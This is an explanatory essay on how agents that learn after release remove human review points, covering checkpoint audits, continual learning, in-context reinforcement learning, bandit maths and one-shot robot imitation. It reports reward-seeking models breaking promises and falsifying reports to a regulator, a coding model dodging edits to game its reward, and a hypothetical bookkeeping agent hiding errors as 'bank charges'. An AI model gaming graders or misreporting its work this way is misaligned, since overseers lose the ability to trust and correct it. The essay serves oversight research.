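# Human Oversight of Agents That Learn New Skills from a Few Trials

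## How fast learning removes the points at which people review an agent

Human oversight of an AI agent means finding out what the agent does, deciding whether that is acceptable, and stopping or correcting the agent when it is not. An agent here is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as a program that opens files, runs code and sends messages, or a robot that sorts parcels. Most oversight has relied on developers training a system, testing a saved copy of it, and releasing the copy that passes. Some agents now learn new skills after release, from a single example or a handful of attempts, and use those skills before any tester has seen them.

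Most such agents are built around a neural network, often a large language model. Its behaviour is determined by its weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training sets, and its context window, which is the text, images or sensor data the model can use to choose its next output. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the system attempts a task many times, and each attempt from start to finish is called a trial. A grader, usually an automatic program, gives each trial a numerical reward, with higher numbers for better results. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A system can also learn from a demonstration, a record of someone performing the task, and some robots now need only one video.

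A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. Developers can load it a month later and get exactly the same network. Checkpoints are the main source of review points, the moments when people can inspect a new behaviour or run tests on it before anyone relies on it.

### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the life of a large language model as four stages in sequence: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. An overseer has a different task at each stage.

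During training, developers choose the tasks and examples, and they can remove a task that rewards bad conduct. They can also save checkpoints and compare them. Freezing the model stops its weights from changing, so a fault that a tester finds on Monday is still there on Friday, and a version name such as GPT-4-0613 refers to the same model whenever somebody writes its documentation or investigates an accident.

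Testers then evaluate the model with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. A bad result can delay the release. After deployment, developers watch inputs and outputs with filters and monitors, gather complaints, and use what they learn to build a new version, which goes through the same stages. The test results stay valid between versions because people use the same model that the testers examined.

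### What a row of checkpoints can reveal

Saved versions can be used for more than final testing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used them to look for a change that ordinary tests miss. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers had to create cases where the grader would reward one thing and someone else would want another.

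They took four checkpoints, from early to late, out of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. From each checkpoint they made pairs of copies and trained these further on invented documents such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents the grader prefers a certain coding habit, say single quotation marks, while another party prefers double ones. The other copy's documents have the preferences reversed. If R is the share of a copy's answers that show the habit, the measure is

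gap = R(grader for, other party against) − R(grader against, other party for).

If a pair of copies uses single quotation marks 80% of the time in one condition and 30% in the other, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. To compare checkpoints, the researchers used log-odds, which behave better when a share is close to 0 or 100%. Each checkpoint needed 36 further-trained copies, one for each combination of three coding habits, six pairings of parties and two directions. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law.

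Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gap between the other parties changed comparatively little. The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, but it cannot finish the task without that tool. Copies of the late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when their documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when the documents described it as rewarding honesty. Copies of the early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

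These results come from one training run of one family of models, on mostly short programming tasks, and the rise was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. The method also assumes that the extra documents changed only the model's predictions of what the grader would reward. But a flaw in the documents would be present at every checkpoint, so it cannot easily explain a difference between early and late checkpoints.

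Testing the released model alone could not have revealed the trend. The researchers needed several fixed versions of the model and time to run the same procedure on each. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, they urge developers to audit checkpoints during training and not only after deployment. An agent that learns a skill without changing its weights leaves no such series to compare, because its checkpoints from before and after learning are identical.

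### Three places where learning can happen after release

Continual learning is learning that continues after release. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort it into three levels by whether the system changes the contents of its context window, an external store, or its weights. In their notation for all three, the system has an internal state z after each turn of a session (one stretch of use with its own context window), and it draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question has the same distribution of answers for every user at any time. In a system that learns, z depends on what has happened so far, so two copies of the same product can develop different distributions of answers to the same question.

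Learning in the context window is the most familiar level. If someone tells a chatbot to write dates the British way, it does so for the rest of the conversation. An inspector can read the correction in the transcript, but she can't read the rule the model has taken from it, which may be broader or narrower than the user meant. To find out, she has to test further cases before the conversation ends, because the model then loses the lesson. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens this limitation to amnesia.

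An agent with an external store keeps what it learns after a session ends. For example, a chatbot with a memory feature notes that a user is vegetarian and leaves meat out of the recipes it suggests a month later. Agent skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads when a task requires them, are also a form of external storage. This level is the easiest to inspect if the store holds plain text, because an inspector can open the file, read the entry, and correct or delete it.

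At the third level, the weights themselves change. In a hypothetical example from the Oxford Martin essay, the weights of a coding assistant called CodeBot change whenever programmers accept or reject its suggestions. An inspector can see that the new weights differ from last month's, but she cannot tell from them what CodeBot has learned, so she has to test it again. Repair is also harder than deleting a harmful document because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. The same weights also make CodeBot refuse dangerous requests. If users who argue with a refusal usually turn out to have honest reasons, CodeBot may gradually learn to refuse less, even if nobody has attacked it.

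The Oxford Martin essay uses the term "continual learning" only for this third level, because memory and document retrieval don't change the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the term more broadly, which is more practical for questions of oversight because any of the three levels can produce behaviour that no tester has seen. Learning can also move between levels within a day. An agent can work something out in its context window at noon and write it to a file at one o'clock, and a developer can train the next set of weights on the transcript that night.

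### The last-mover advantage

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in a series on language-model agents, describes how learning after release takes away the "last-mover advantage" of safety teams. Previously, developers could add safety training and run their tests after the model had acquired its abilities, and nothing later altered the weights. When a system learns after release, the customer's tasks, documents and rewards change it after the safety team has finished.

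The essay describes three safeguards that weaken when an agent keeps learning after release. Developers can screen training tasks for bad incentives, but nobody screens the tasks that customers give an agent. Those tasks could teach it bad habits, much as staff whose pay depends on billable hours may become less honest about their time. Removing dangerous material from the training data also protects less if an agent can read the material later, perhaps one harmless-looking piece at a time. Tests before release become less informative too. Evaluators could fill an agent's memory with invented records, but months of real work produce chains of cause and effect that are hard to fake. They could instead test checkpoints at intervals during deployment, which would take a lot of money and staff.

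The developers' advantage was never complete, because users could always act after them by putting something persuasive into the context window. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that long conversations can already weaken a model's safeguards. These effects used to end with the session, but stored notes and changed weights carry them into later sessions.

How much this matters depends on whether people can read what the agent has learned and whether the learning is bounded, meaning that the agent cannot drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that testers examined. The essay expresses cautious optimism about bounded learning stored as text, and the greatest worry about unlimited changes to weights. It also suggests that developers give the agent a short round of training in good character before each redeployment, so that at least once a day they are again the last to shape its behavior.

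### A bookkeeping agent, trained slowly and taught quickly

Suppose a software company sells an agent that keeps the books for small firms. Many of these firms take card payments through a processor that combines a day's sales into one deposit and subtracts its fee. The deposit doesn't match any single invoice, so the agent has to learn to split it into the individual sales and the fee.

In the slow version, the company trains this skill into the weights over four weeks, with seven review points. An accountant reviews the practice tasks and the reward before training starts. The engineers save and test a checkpoint every Friday, four in all. The last checkpoint goes through a full evaluation, and then one friendly customer tries it on a copy of its own accounts. At any of these points, somebody can object before a real ledger has changed.

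In the fast version, the agent has never handled the processor's deposits, and its weights have been frozen since spring. At 2:00, a bookkeeper asks it to reconcile a practice copy of January's bank statement. After each attempt, the accounting program returns the number of unmatched lines, and fewer lines mean a higher reward. The first attempt leaves fourteen. The agent keeps that result in its context window and tries other approaches, which leave nine and then three. The fourth attempt, at 2:27, leaves none, and at 2:28 the agent starts on the real accounts for February.

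In this case, the process has no point at which people review the new skill. The company did test the agent in the spring, but that was before it had learned the skill. A patient reader could learn a good deal from the transcript of the four attempts, but the process continues whether or not anyone reads it.

Skipping the minute of review could lead to costly errors. An agent can reach zero unmatched lines by dividing each deposit correctly into sales and fee, or by matching the easy invoices and posting whatever is left over as "bank charges". The accounting program gives both routines a perfect score, but a bookkeeper who opened three of January's entries would see which one the agent had learned. If the agent saves its routine as a note that evening, she can read it on Wednesday morning, but by then the agent has processed the rest of the year.

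### Putting review points back

Even if an agent learns a skill in half an hour, it can wait for review before using it. The company could set the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and enforces its permissions, to withhold access to the real ledger until the bookkeeper has approved January's entries. That would restore one review point with a short delay. The company could restore another by requiring the agent to write down its routine and someone to accept the note before the agent works from it.

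Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend mechanisms of this kind to developers. Gated adaptation limits a system to the amount of experience over which evaluators can predict its behaviour. A circuit-breaker pauses or rolls back learning when a monitor detects that the system is becoming unpredictable. They also propose that evaluators study how behaviour develops over a whole course of experience, in part by pausing learning at regular intervals in a test environment and measuring the system each time. They think it is infeasible to run full tests after every small update to a system that adapts often and separately for each user, so somebody has to choose which changes justify a stop.

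A commercial product shows that such stops can fit a fast schedule. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how they retrain Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor, on users' reactions. They collect billions of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) from live use, turn the reactions into rewards, and adjust the model's weights. Then they test the new checkpoint and release it only if it has not become significantly worse. Pacchiardi and colleagues would probably not count this as continual learning, since they exclude new versions that a provider releases. Cursor still freezes and evaluates each version before release, but it has shortened the whole cycle from months to about five hours.

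Five hours leaves time for little besides automatic tests, which can only catch what their designers thought to measure. At one stage Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward never penalised it for code it had not written. The share of responses in which it edited anything began to fall. Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

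## Learning from rewards inside the context window

The bookkeeping agent improved over four attempts without any change to its weights. On the second attempt it could draw on one earlier attempt and its score, and on the fourth it could draw on three. A network with fixed weights gives different outputs for different inputs, so a longer record of attempts and scores can lead to better actions. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

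### A policy that takes in the whole history

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into probabilities for its next action. In ordinary reinforcement learning the policy depends only on the current situation and the weights, usually written θ. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, define the in-context kind by giving the policy a second input, the context. In the simplest case the context holds everything that has happened so far:

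h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_1, o_1, a_1, r_2, …, o_t)

a_t ~ π_θ(· | h_t)

Here o is an observation, a is an action and r is a reward. The second line means that the agent draws its action from the probabilities that the policy π gives for the history h. The count t continues across trials, so the history includes earlier attempts at the same task. The history grows while θ stays fixed. After each action, a grader or the environment returns a reward, the harness adds the action and the reward to the context window, and the network processes the longer record before it chooses again.

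A network with random weights would do nothing useful with a longer record. Meta-reinforcement learning trains it to do so by using many tasks and counting the reward from a whole series of trials at each one. If p is the distribution from which the trainer draws a task M, and the agent gets N trials of T steps, training looks for the weights that maximise

J(θ) = E_{M~p} [ Σ_{n=1…N} Σ_{t=1…T} r_t^(n) ],

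which is the total reward over N trials, averaged over many tasks. Under this objective a poor first trial costs little if it uncovers something that raises the reward in later ones. Training therefore favours networks that explore early, trying actions to find out what they do, and then exploit what they have found. The slow learning takes place in the weights, over thousands of tasks. It produces a network that can learn quickly from its history when it meets a new task.

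### A two-armed bandit after five trials

The smallest task that calls for exploration is a bandit, named after the slot machine. Suppose a machine has two arms, A and B. Each pays out with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know, and each pull is one trial. Before the first pull, every pay rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely for each arm. After five pulls, arm A has paid out on 3 of 4 pulls and arm B on 0 of 1.

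With these uniform priors, an arm that has paid s times in n pulls has a pay rate that follows a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution, and its average is (s + 1)/(n + 2). That gives 4/6, or 67%, for A and 1/3, or 33%, for B. To find the chance that A is better, take some value p for A's pay rate. The probability that B's rate is lower than p is 1 − (1 − p)², which equals 2p − p². Averaging over A's distribution, where p has mean 2/3 and p² has mean 10/21, gives

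P(A better than B) = 2 × 2/3 − 10/21 = 6/7 ≈ 86%.

A greedy agent always pulls the arm with the higher estimate, which is A. A would have to fail seven times in a row before its estimate dropped below B's, even though there is a one-in-seven chance that B is the better arm. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, still tries B sometimes. The agent draws one plausible reward rate for each arm from that arm's distribution and pulls the arm with the higher draw. A's draw is higher 86% of the time, so the agent pulls B the other 14%. If B then gives a reward, the chance that A is better falls to 71%, and if B fails, it rises to 93%.

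Anyone running posterior sampling as an ordinary program can read the four counts that determine its next choice, but a trained network may behave identically without storing those counts where an inspector could find them.

### Four early methods, from RL² to AdA

RL², which Yan Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and kept that memory across trials at the same task. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained the network's weights. Agents of this generation did well on tasks similar to those in their training but much less well on others. Moeini and colleagues report one hypothesis for the difference, which is that the network may have been identifying the training task most like the new one and acting as if the two were the same. Such an agent can appear to be learning when it is only selecting from routines it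 already has.

In Algorithm Distillation (2022), Michael Laskin and colleagues recorded the learning histories of existing reinforcement learning algorithms, from clumsy early trials to skilled late ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each next action. The actions improve over the course of each history, so a network that predicts them well must itself improve as it acts. Moeini and colleagues credit this work with the first remarkable success outside the training tasks. The network did nearly as well as standard bandit algorithms on bandit problems where the best strategies from training performed badly.

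Decision-Pretrained Transformers, introduced by Jonathan Lee and colleagues in 2023, are shown a set of past interactions, which may be poor ones, and trained to predict the action that a strong policy would take. When the evidence is incomplete, the network predicts best by giving each action the probability that it is the best one. After training on enough two-armed bandits with pay rates drawn uniformly at random, an ideal network would give A a probability of 86% on the record above, and would carry out posterior sampling without having been programmed to.

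Google DeepMind returned to reinforcement learning on a much larger scale with its agent AdA (2023). Jakob Bauer and colleagues trained AdA on a vast range of automatically generated tasks in a simulated 3D world, choosing ones slightly beyond its current ability. AdA could master unfamiliar tasks within a handful of trials, about as fast as human players. Its performance on new tasks improved with larger networks, longer training and more varied tasks.

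### Putting scores in a prompt

All four methods needed special training. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general-purpose language models could already learn from rewards. The model answers a task, and a grader gives the answer a numerical score. Every new prompt contains the task and all earlier answers, each followed by the word "Reward" and its score. In the best-performing version, the prompts alternate between asking for an answer unlike any before and asking for the best answer the model can give in light of the scores.

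One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played, and the same model, under a different prompt, scored each step from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to lead to 24. After 50 trials, the model had solved 90% of 100 problems at least once. Among the comparison methods, Best-of-N, which draws many separate answers and keeps the best, reached 49%, even though it could use the true results to choose. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its answer in words and revises it, reached 47%. Reflexion, in which the model writes a reflection after each attempt, reached 44%.

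In the 90% figure, a problem counts as solved if any of the 50 answers was correct. The success rate on any single trial was lower, and it rose and fell as the prompts switched between exploring and exploiting. This matters little for arithmetic, where anyone can check an answer, but it would matter for a task where a mistake in one trial does damage.

The model's gains depended on the rewards. Performance fell when the researchers set every reward to zero, and also when they kept only the latest three trials in the context window. In another test, the model had to write the abstracts of scientific papers that appeared after its training data ended, and it received a score for how much each attempt overlapped with the real text. The score alone gave it information about these unseen texts, and the model kept improving over 200 trials, while Best-of-N and Reflexion soon levelled off.

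The advantage over other methods was smaller elsewhere. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning improved from 23% to 47% with rewards, compared with 43% with Self-Refine. With extended reasoning, it scored 80% with rewards and 83% with Self-Refine.

### Training a language model to use its early attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, brought the older objective to language models. Their method, LaMer, gives an agent up to three trials at each training task, all from the same starting point. After a failed trial the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next, and this goes into the context window for the following trial. An action in trial n gets credit for

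G^(n) = g^(n) + Σ_{m>n} γ^(m−n) g^(m),

where g^(n) is the reward still to come in that trial and g^(m) is the reward of a later one. With the default γ of 0.6, an action gets 6 points of credit for a next trial worth 10. A γ of zero would bring back ordinary training, in which only the current trial matters.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, on MineSweeper and on Webshop, a simulated shopping site. They compared LaMer with several ordinary reinforcement learning methods, the strongest of which was GiGPO, and gave them all the same number of practice trials. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent had solved after one, two and three attempts.

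| Task | Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

GiGPO's agent hardly improved after its first attempt. LaMer's agent did worse than GiGPO's on the first attempt at MineSweeper and Webshop but better on the second. A tester who gave each agent only one attempt would therefore rank them in the wrong order on two of the three tasks and underestimate what LaMer's agent can do with another attempt.

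Training made a large difference for a model of this size. Without it, no prompting method, including Reflexion, got Qwen3-4B above 13% on any of the three tasks. The skill also carried over to new kinds of task. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the researchers left two types of chore out of training. LaMer's agent completed 81% of one type and 50% of the other, compared with 58% and 36% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

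The agent did best when its memory held only the written reflections. With this setup it solved 80.5% of MineSweeper games within three attempts, compared with 74.4% when it also had the full record of earlier trials and 69.5% when it had only that record. Jiang and colleagues suspect that reflections give shorter and more focused guidance. A developer who follows this result will drop the raw record from the context window, so the harness has to save a copy elsewhere for anyone to review it.

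### How quickly the best models now learn within a session

ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning in unfamiliar, game-like environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an agent has to gather information by acting, work out how the environment behaves, identify a goal from only occasional rewards, and plan how to reach it.

The top score rose from under 8% to 100% in about four months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8% until Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 overtook it. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the new record, as of 24 July, as 30.2%. By 17 November, ARC Prize had published scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Several smaller models from October and November scored below 6%, including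 Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%.

An agent's performance depends on its harness as well as its model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a harness where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, in a harness that preserved its internal reasoning between requests in a form that outsiders can't read. The higher-scoring harness therefore leaves an overseer less to read. The runs also used different reasoning-effort settings, so the harness may not account for the whole gap.

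### Settling too early

Many language models explore less than a good bandit algorithm would. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit problems with 10 or 20 arms and 50 pulls. With 10 arms, the two larger models tried 65% of the arms and the smallest tried 40%, and the models rarely tried a new arm after the tenth pull. With 20 arms, even the largest models left 55% untried. That figure overstates the problem somewhat, since the researchers consider 50 pulls too few for 20 arms. The models were also small or medium-sized and are now old.

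The remedy that worked best was to have every arm tried once at the start. The models then chose almost as well as possible, which shows that they could interpret the evidence but had not been collecting it themselves. Developers could build the same rule into a harness for tasks where trying each option once is safe.

More recent models have shown a similar weakness on realistic problems. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose laboratory experiments over ten rounds, with real results from seven published datasets. The models kept proposing experiments close to those already in the context window, and explicitly instructing them to explore made no difference. When the researchers removed the list of past results but left the model a statistical tool trained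 on them, it chose uncertain options about as often as posterior sampling does. Having past results in the context window lets a model learn from them, but also seems to keep it close to what it has already tried.

The models also overreacted to new results. In the bandit, a pull of B moves the chance that A is better from 86% to either 71% or 93%, but the average of these, weighted by how likely each result is, is still 86%. A consistent learner cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower its belief on average, because it would already have adjusted the belief. Akke and colleagues tested for this property and found that all five models shifted their beliefs further than the evidence justified, most of all after the first batch of results, so one lucky trial can have a large effect on what follows.

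Even the names of the options can interfere with learning. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) measured regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best of three arms) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the arms had random strings for names, Qwen3-32B's regret was about 0.15, the same as a standard bandit algorithm's. When the worst arm was labeled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", its regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the task. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was less affected, with regret below 0.3. The models also explored far more after negative rewards than after positive ones, so a developer can change how an agent learns just by shifting the scale of the scores.

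In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other? (2026)*, each agent could pass its task to either of two peers over 50 rounds. The agents usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. The bookkeeping agent could similarly settle on "bank charges" if that is the first routine it tries that leaves no unmatched lines. A greedy learner would then have no reason to look for the correct routine.

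The models that now lead on ARC-AGI-3 are newer than any in these studies and may explore better. Their scores cannot establish whether they also explore better in office work, where an agent often finds an acceptable routine immediately and nothing forces it to search further.

### When the task changes midway

An agent's history is useful only while it describes the current task. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys what happens when the rewards, available actions, constraints or environment change while the weights stay fixed. Old evidence can become stale or misleading, then become useful again if earlier conditions return. The agent therefore has to work out both the current rule and which parts of its history still support it.

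In the bandit, long experience can make this harder. Suppose arm A has paid 30 times in 40, arm B has still paid 0 times in 1, and A then stops paying. A greedy agent that assumes fixed pay rates will pull A 52 more times before its estimate for A falls below its estimate for B. With the earlier record of 3 in 4, it would have needed only seven more pulls. An agent that gave more weight to recent trials would switch sooner, but a run of bad luck would also mislead it more easily.

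In bookkeeping, such a change could be a new fee schedule at the card processor. The agent's context window would hold dozens of reconciliations that were correct under the old schedule, and each would be evidence for a split that is now wrong. Someone who knows about the change can tell the agent or start a fresh session.

### What an overseer can see

An overseer can tell from the reward whether the agent is improving by the grader's standard, but not how the agent earns its score, as with the two bookkeeping routines.

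She can learn much more from the record of attempts, provided the harness keeps all of it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how reviewers downloaded the actions and written reasoning from every public game the two models had played, wrote down the correct strategy for each game, and had AI coding tools compare the reasoning with that strategy to find where the models went wrong. This works when the reviewers know the correct strategy in advance. If an agent has found its own way of doing a task, they may have nothing to compare its reasoning with.

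An agent's written reflections are an uncertain guide to what it will do, even though they look like the most direct evidence of what it has learned. LaMer rewards a reflection for the success of the next trial, not for being accurate or complete. Reflection can also lead a model to reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. When Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma model to work through a standard bandit algorithm, 87% of its calculations identified the right arm. But in 64% of the cases where it had reasoned correctly, it instead pulled the best of the arms it had already tried.

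Akke and colleagues used a language model to extract beliefs from over 13,000 reasoning traces. The options that a model described as promising corresponded fairly well to those it chose, with a correlation of 0.76. Although 92% of the traces mentioned exploring, a model's stated intention to explore had almost no relation to how much it actually explored. An overseer can therefore put some trust in what a model writes about its options, but much less in what it writes about how it is searching.

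None of these records contains the rule the model has inferred. Song and colleagues looked for signs of it in Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the components that control which earlier text the network draws on. Of the heads they examined, 29% responded differently to high-reward and low-reward answers, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the network uses the rewards, but it doesn't show what rule the network infers from them.

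An overseer can still test the rule from outside. Because the weights are fixed, a complete copy of the context window, including any hidden reasoning state, preserves what the agent has learned. She can run the agent from that copy as often as she likes. A hundred runs from the five-trial bandit record would yield about 86 choices of A if the network had learned posterior sampling, and 100 if it were greedy. The bookkeeper could give a copy of her agent a deposit that includes a customer's refund, which none of January's deposits did, and see where it posts the difference.

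## Learning a task from one or a few demonstrations

An agent that learns from rewards has to make its own attempts, and some of them fail. A person who knows the task can shorten this trial and error by demonstrating the task once on camera. Few-shot imitation means performing a new task after seeing one or a few such demonstrations. In its fastest form, the recording goes into the agent's context window and the agent acts on it immediately, without updating its weights.

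### How a demonstration reaches the policy

Developers usually teach a robot a new task by fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on examples of that task. They collect hours of demonstrations, often by steering the robot remotely, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights until the robot's actions match the recorded ones. This produces a new checkpoint that testers can examine.

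Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, made the demonstration an input to the policy instead:

a ~ π_θ(a | o, d)

Here d is the recorded demonstration, and o and θ are the observation and the weights, as before. The same network performs another task if someone swaps d for another recording, and it loses the skill if someone deletes d.

Duan and colleagues trained such a network on pairs of demonstrations of the same block-stacking task, with the blocks starting in different places. The network received all of the first demonstration and one moment from the second, and had to predict the action recorded at that moment. Copying the first demonstration would have failed because the blocks were in different places, so the network had to learn what the two demonstrations had in common. After training on 140 arrangements of blocks, it could also build arrangements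 that were not in its training data, though it did worse on the longer ones.

That network took the coordinates of the blocks as input. Later that year, *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning* (2017) extended one-shot learning to camera images, using a method that slightly adjusted the network's weights for each new task. Both projects covered narrow families of tasks, while the robot foundation models of 2026 cover much wider ones because they are large networks trained on many kinds of physical work.

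A network can make poor use of a demonstration in its context window. Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026), in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, found that the variety of training tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations of each. After training on 2,000 drawings in simulation, their network could copy a drawing it had not trained on from one demonstration, with 81% less error than a network that saw only a picture of the finished drawing.

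In one laundry experiment, training covered only three kinds of fold. When the demonstration showed the bottom of a garment being folded upwards, the robot did the same in 15 of 25 attempts, but in 6 others it folded in the right sleeve instead. A comparison robot that took instructions in words got this fold right all 25 times. The first robot could evidently fold laundry, but it could not reliably tell from the demonstration which fold the person wanted.

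### GEN-1.5: a few seconds of demonstration

In August 2026 the robotics company Generalist AI described a model that can learn from demonstrations, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. According to the company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the ability emerged from more than eight months of training on recordings of physical activity in homes, warehouses and factories. The model's context window holds 30 seconds of video and other sensor data. A user adds one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot starts the task immediately. The demonstration can come from a person using handheld grippers, the robot itself or a simulator.

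The robot succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks. Generalist AI's examples include handling zippers, opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. The company describes skills learned this way as more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

Generalist AI's engineers also tried very brief fine-tuning. They used five minutes of data per task, about 50 demonstrations, and made ten gradient steps (single adjustments of the model's weights). Average success rose to 83%. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of steps to learn a new task. The training changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which the company takes as a sign that it slightly rearranged existing knowledge rather than building new abilities from scratch.

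An overseer can't safely judge an update by its size, since a weight change of 0.15% was enough to teach a robot a new physical task. A rule that exempted small weight changes from review would have let all ten of these skills through. The brief fine-tuning does at least produce a new checkpoint that overseers can test.

### S1: from a video to a ten-minute task

Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, also from August 2026, describes a model trained from the start to learn tasks from demonstrations. In every training episode, the only description of the task was a demonstration, which could come from a different scene, camera angle or body. The model therefore had to learn to infer the demonstrator's intent from video. S1 can perform an unfamiliar task lasting up to ten minutes by following one video, such as making pour-over coffee or cooking a pancake.

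Skild AI published a timeline of a robot learning to pot a plant. The supplies arrived at the company's office at 8:54 p.m., and recording began at 9:16. By 9:22 the team had one video of a person doing the task, and at 9:27 the robot began doing it autonomously. In those five minutes, someone could have rewatched the video but not run a series of tests.

Skild AI measured what video demonstrations add by training two policies on the same data, one that took its tasks from demonstrations and one that took them from written instructions. With 100,000 hours of training data, the demonstration policy completed 66% of the steps in unseen tasks and the language policy completed 9%. The company then fine-tuned the language policy on the new tasks, and it needed about 380 training episodes to match what the other policy did with one demonstration. With 2,000 episodes it reached 86%, so fine-tuning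 still produces the more reliable robot if a developer has time to do it.

The 66% is a rate per step, and people helped to produce it. Whenever the robot failed, somebody stepped in and put things right so that the evaluators could grade the remaining steps. Without that help, a failed step can end the whole task. If each step succeeded independently with a probability of 66%, the chance of completing ten in a row would be

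0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.016,

or less than 2%. To finish a ten-step task half the time, the robot would need to succeed at about 93% of steps. Real steps are not independent. S1 often retries after a mistake, and if its failures cluster in a few bad attempts, it will complete more of the others than this calculation suggests. Even so, a robot at this level needs a person nearby or a detector that notices when a step has failed.

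### What one red cup leaves open

Duan and colleagues wrote in their introduction that demonstrations can communicate essentially any manipulation task unambiguously. They were more cautious in their conclusion, proposing several demonstrations when one leaves the objective unclear.

Suppose a woman wants to teach a household robot to clear a table. A red cup stands on it and, farther from the robot, a white plate. She puts the cup on the left shelf and stops. At least four rules fit what she did:

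- Put that particular cup on the left shelf.
- Put all cups there.
- Put all red things there.
- Put whatever is nearest there.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each rule after the demonstration:

P(rule | demonstration) ∝ P(demonstration | rule) × P(rule)

All four rules predict exactly what she did, so the first factor on the right is the same for each, and the demonstration gives no reason to prefer one over another. A robot that considered them equally likely beforehand still gives each a probability of 25%. If its earlier training had made "whatever is nearest" twice as likely as any other rule, that rule would now have 40% and the others 20% each. The robot's choice therefore depends on its training, which the woman has never seen.

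Repeating the demonstration with the cup in a slightly different place would not rule out any of the four rules. A second demonstration is more useful if each rule would lead to a different outcome. So she puts the red cup back, adds a blue cup and a red bowl, and moves the white plate to the spot nearest the robot.

| Rule | What goes on the left shelf |
|---|---|
| That particular cup | Red cup |
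| All cups | Red cup and blue cup |
| All red things | Red cup and red bowl |
| Whatever is nearest | White plate |

When she moves the two cups and leaves the bowl and the plate, "all cups" is the only interpretation that remains. A blue cup alone on the table would have been a less careful choice, because moving it would have ruled out "that particular cup" and "all red things", but not "whatever is nearest".

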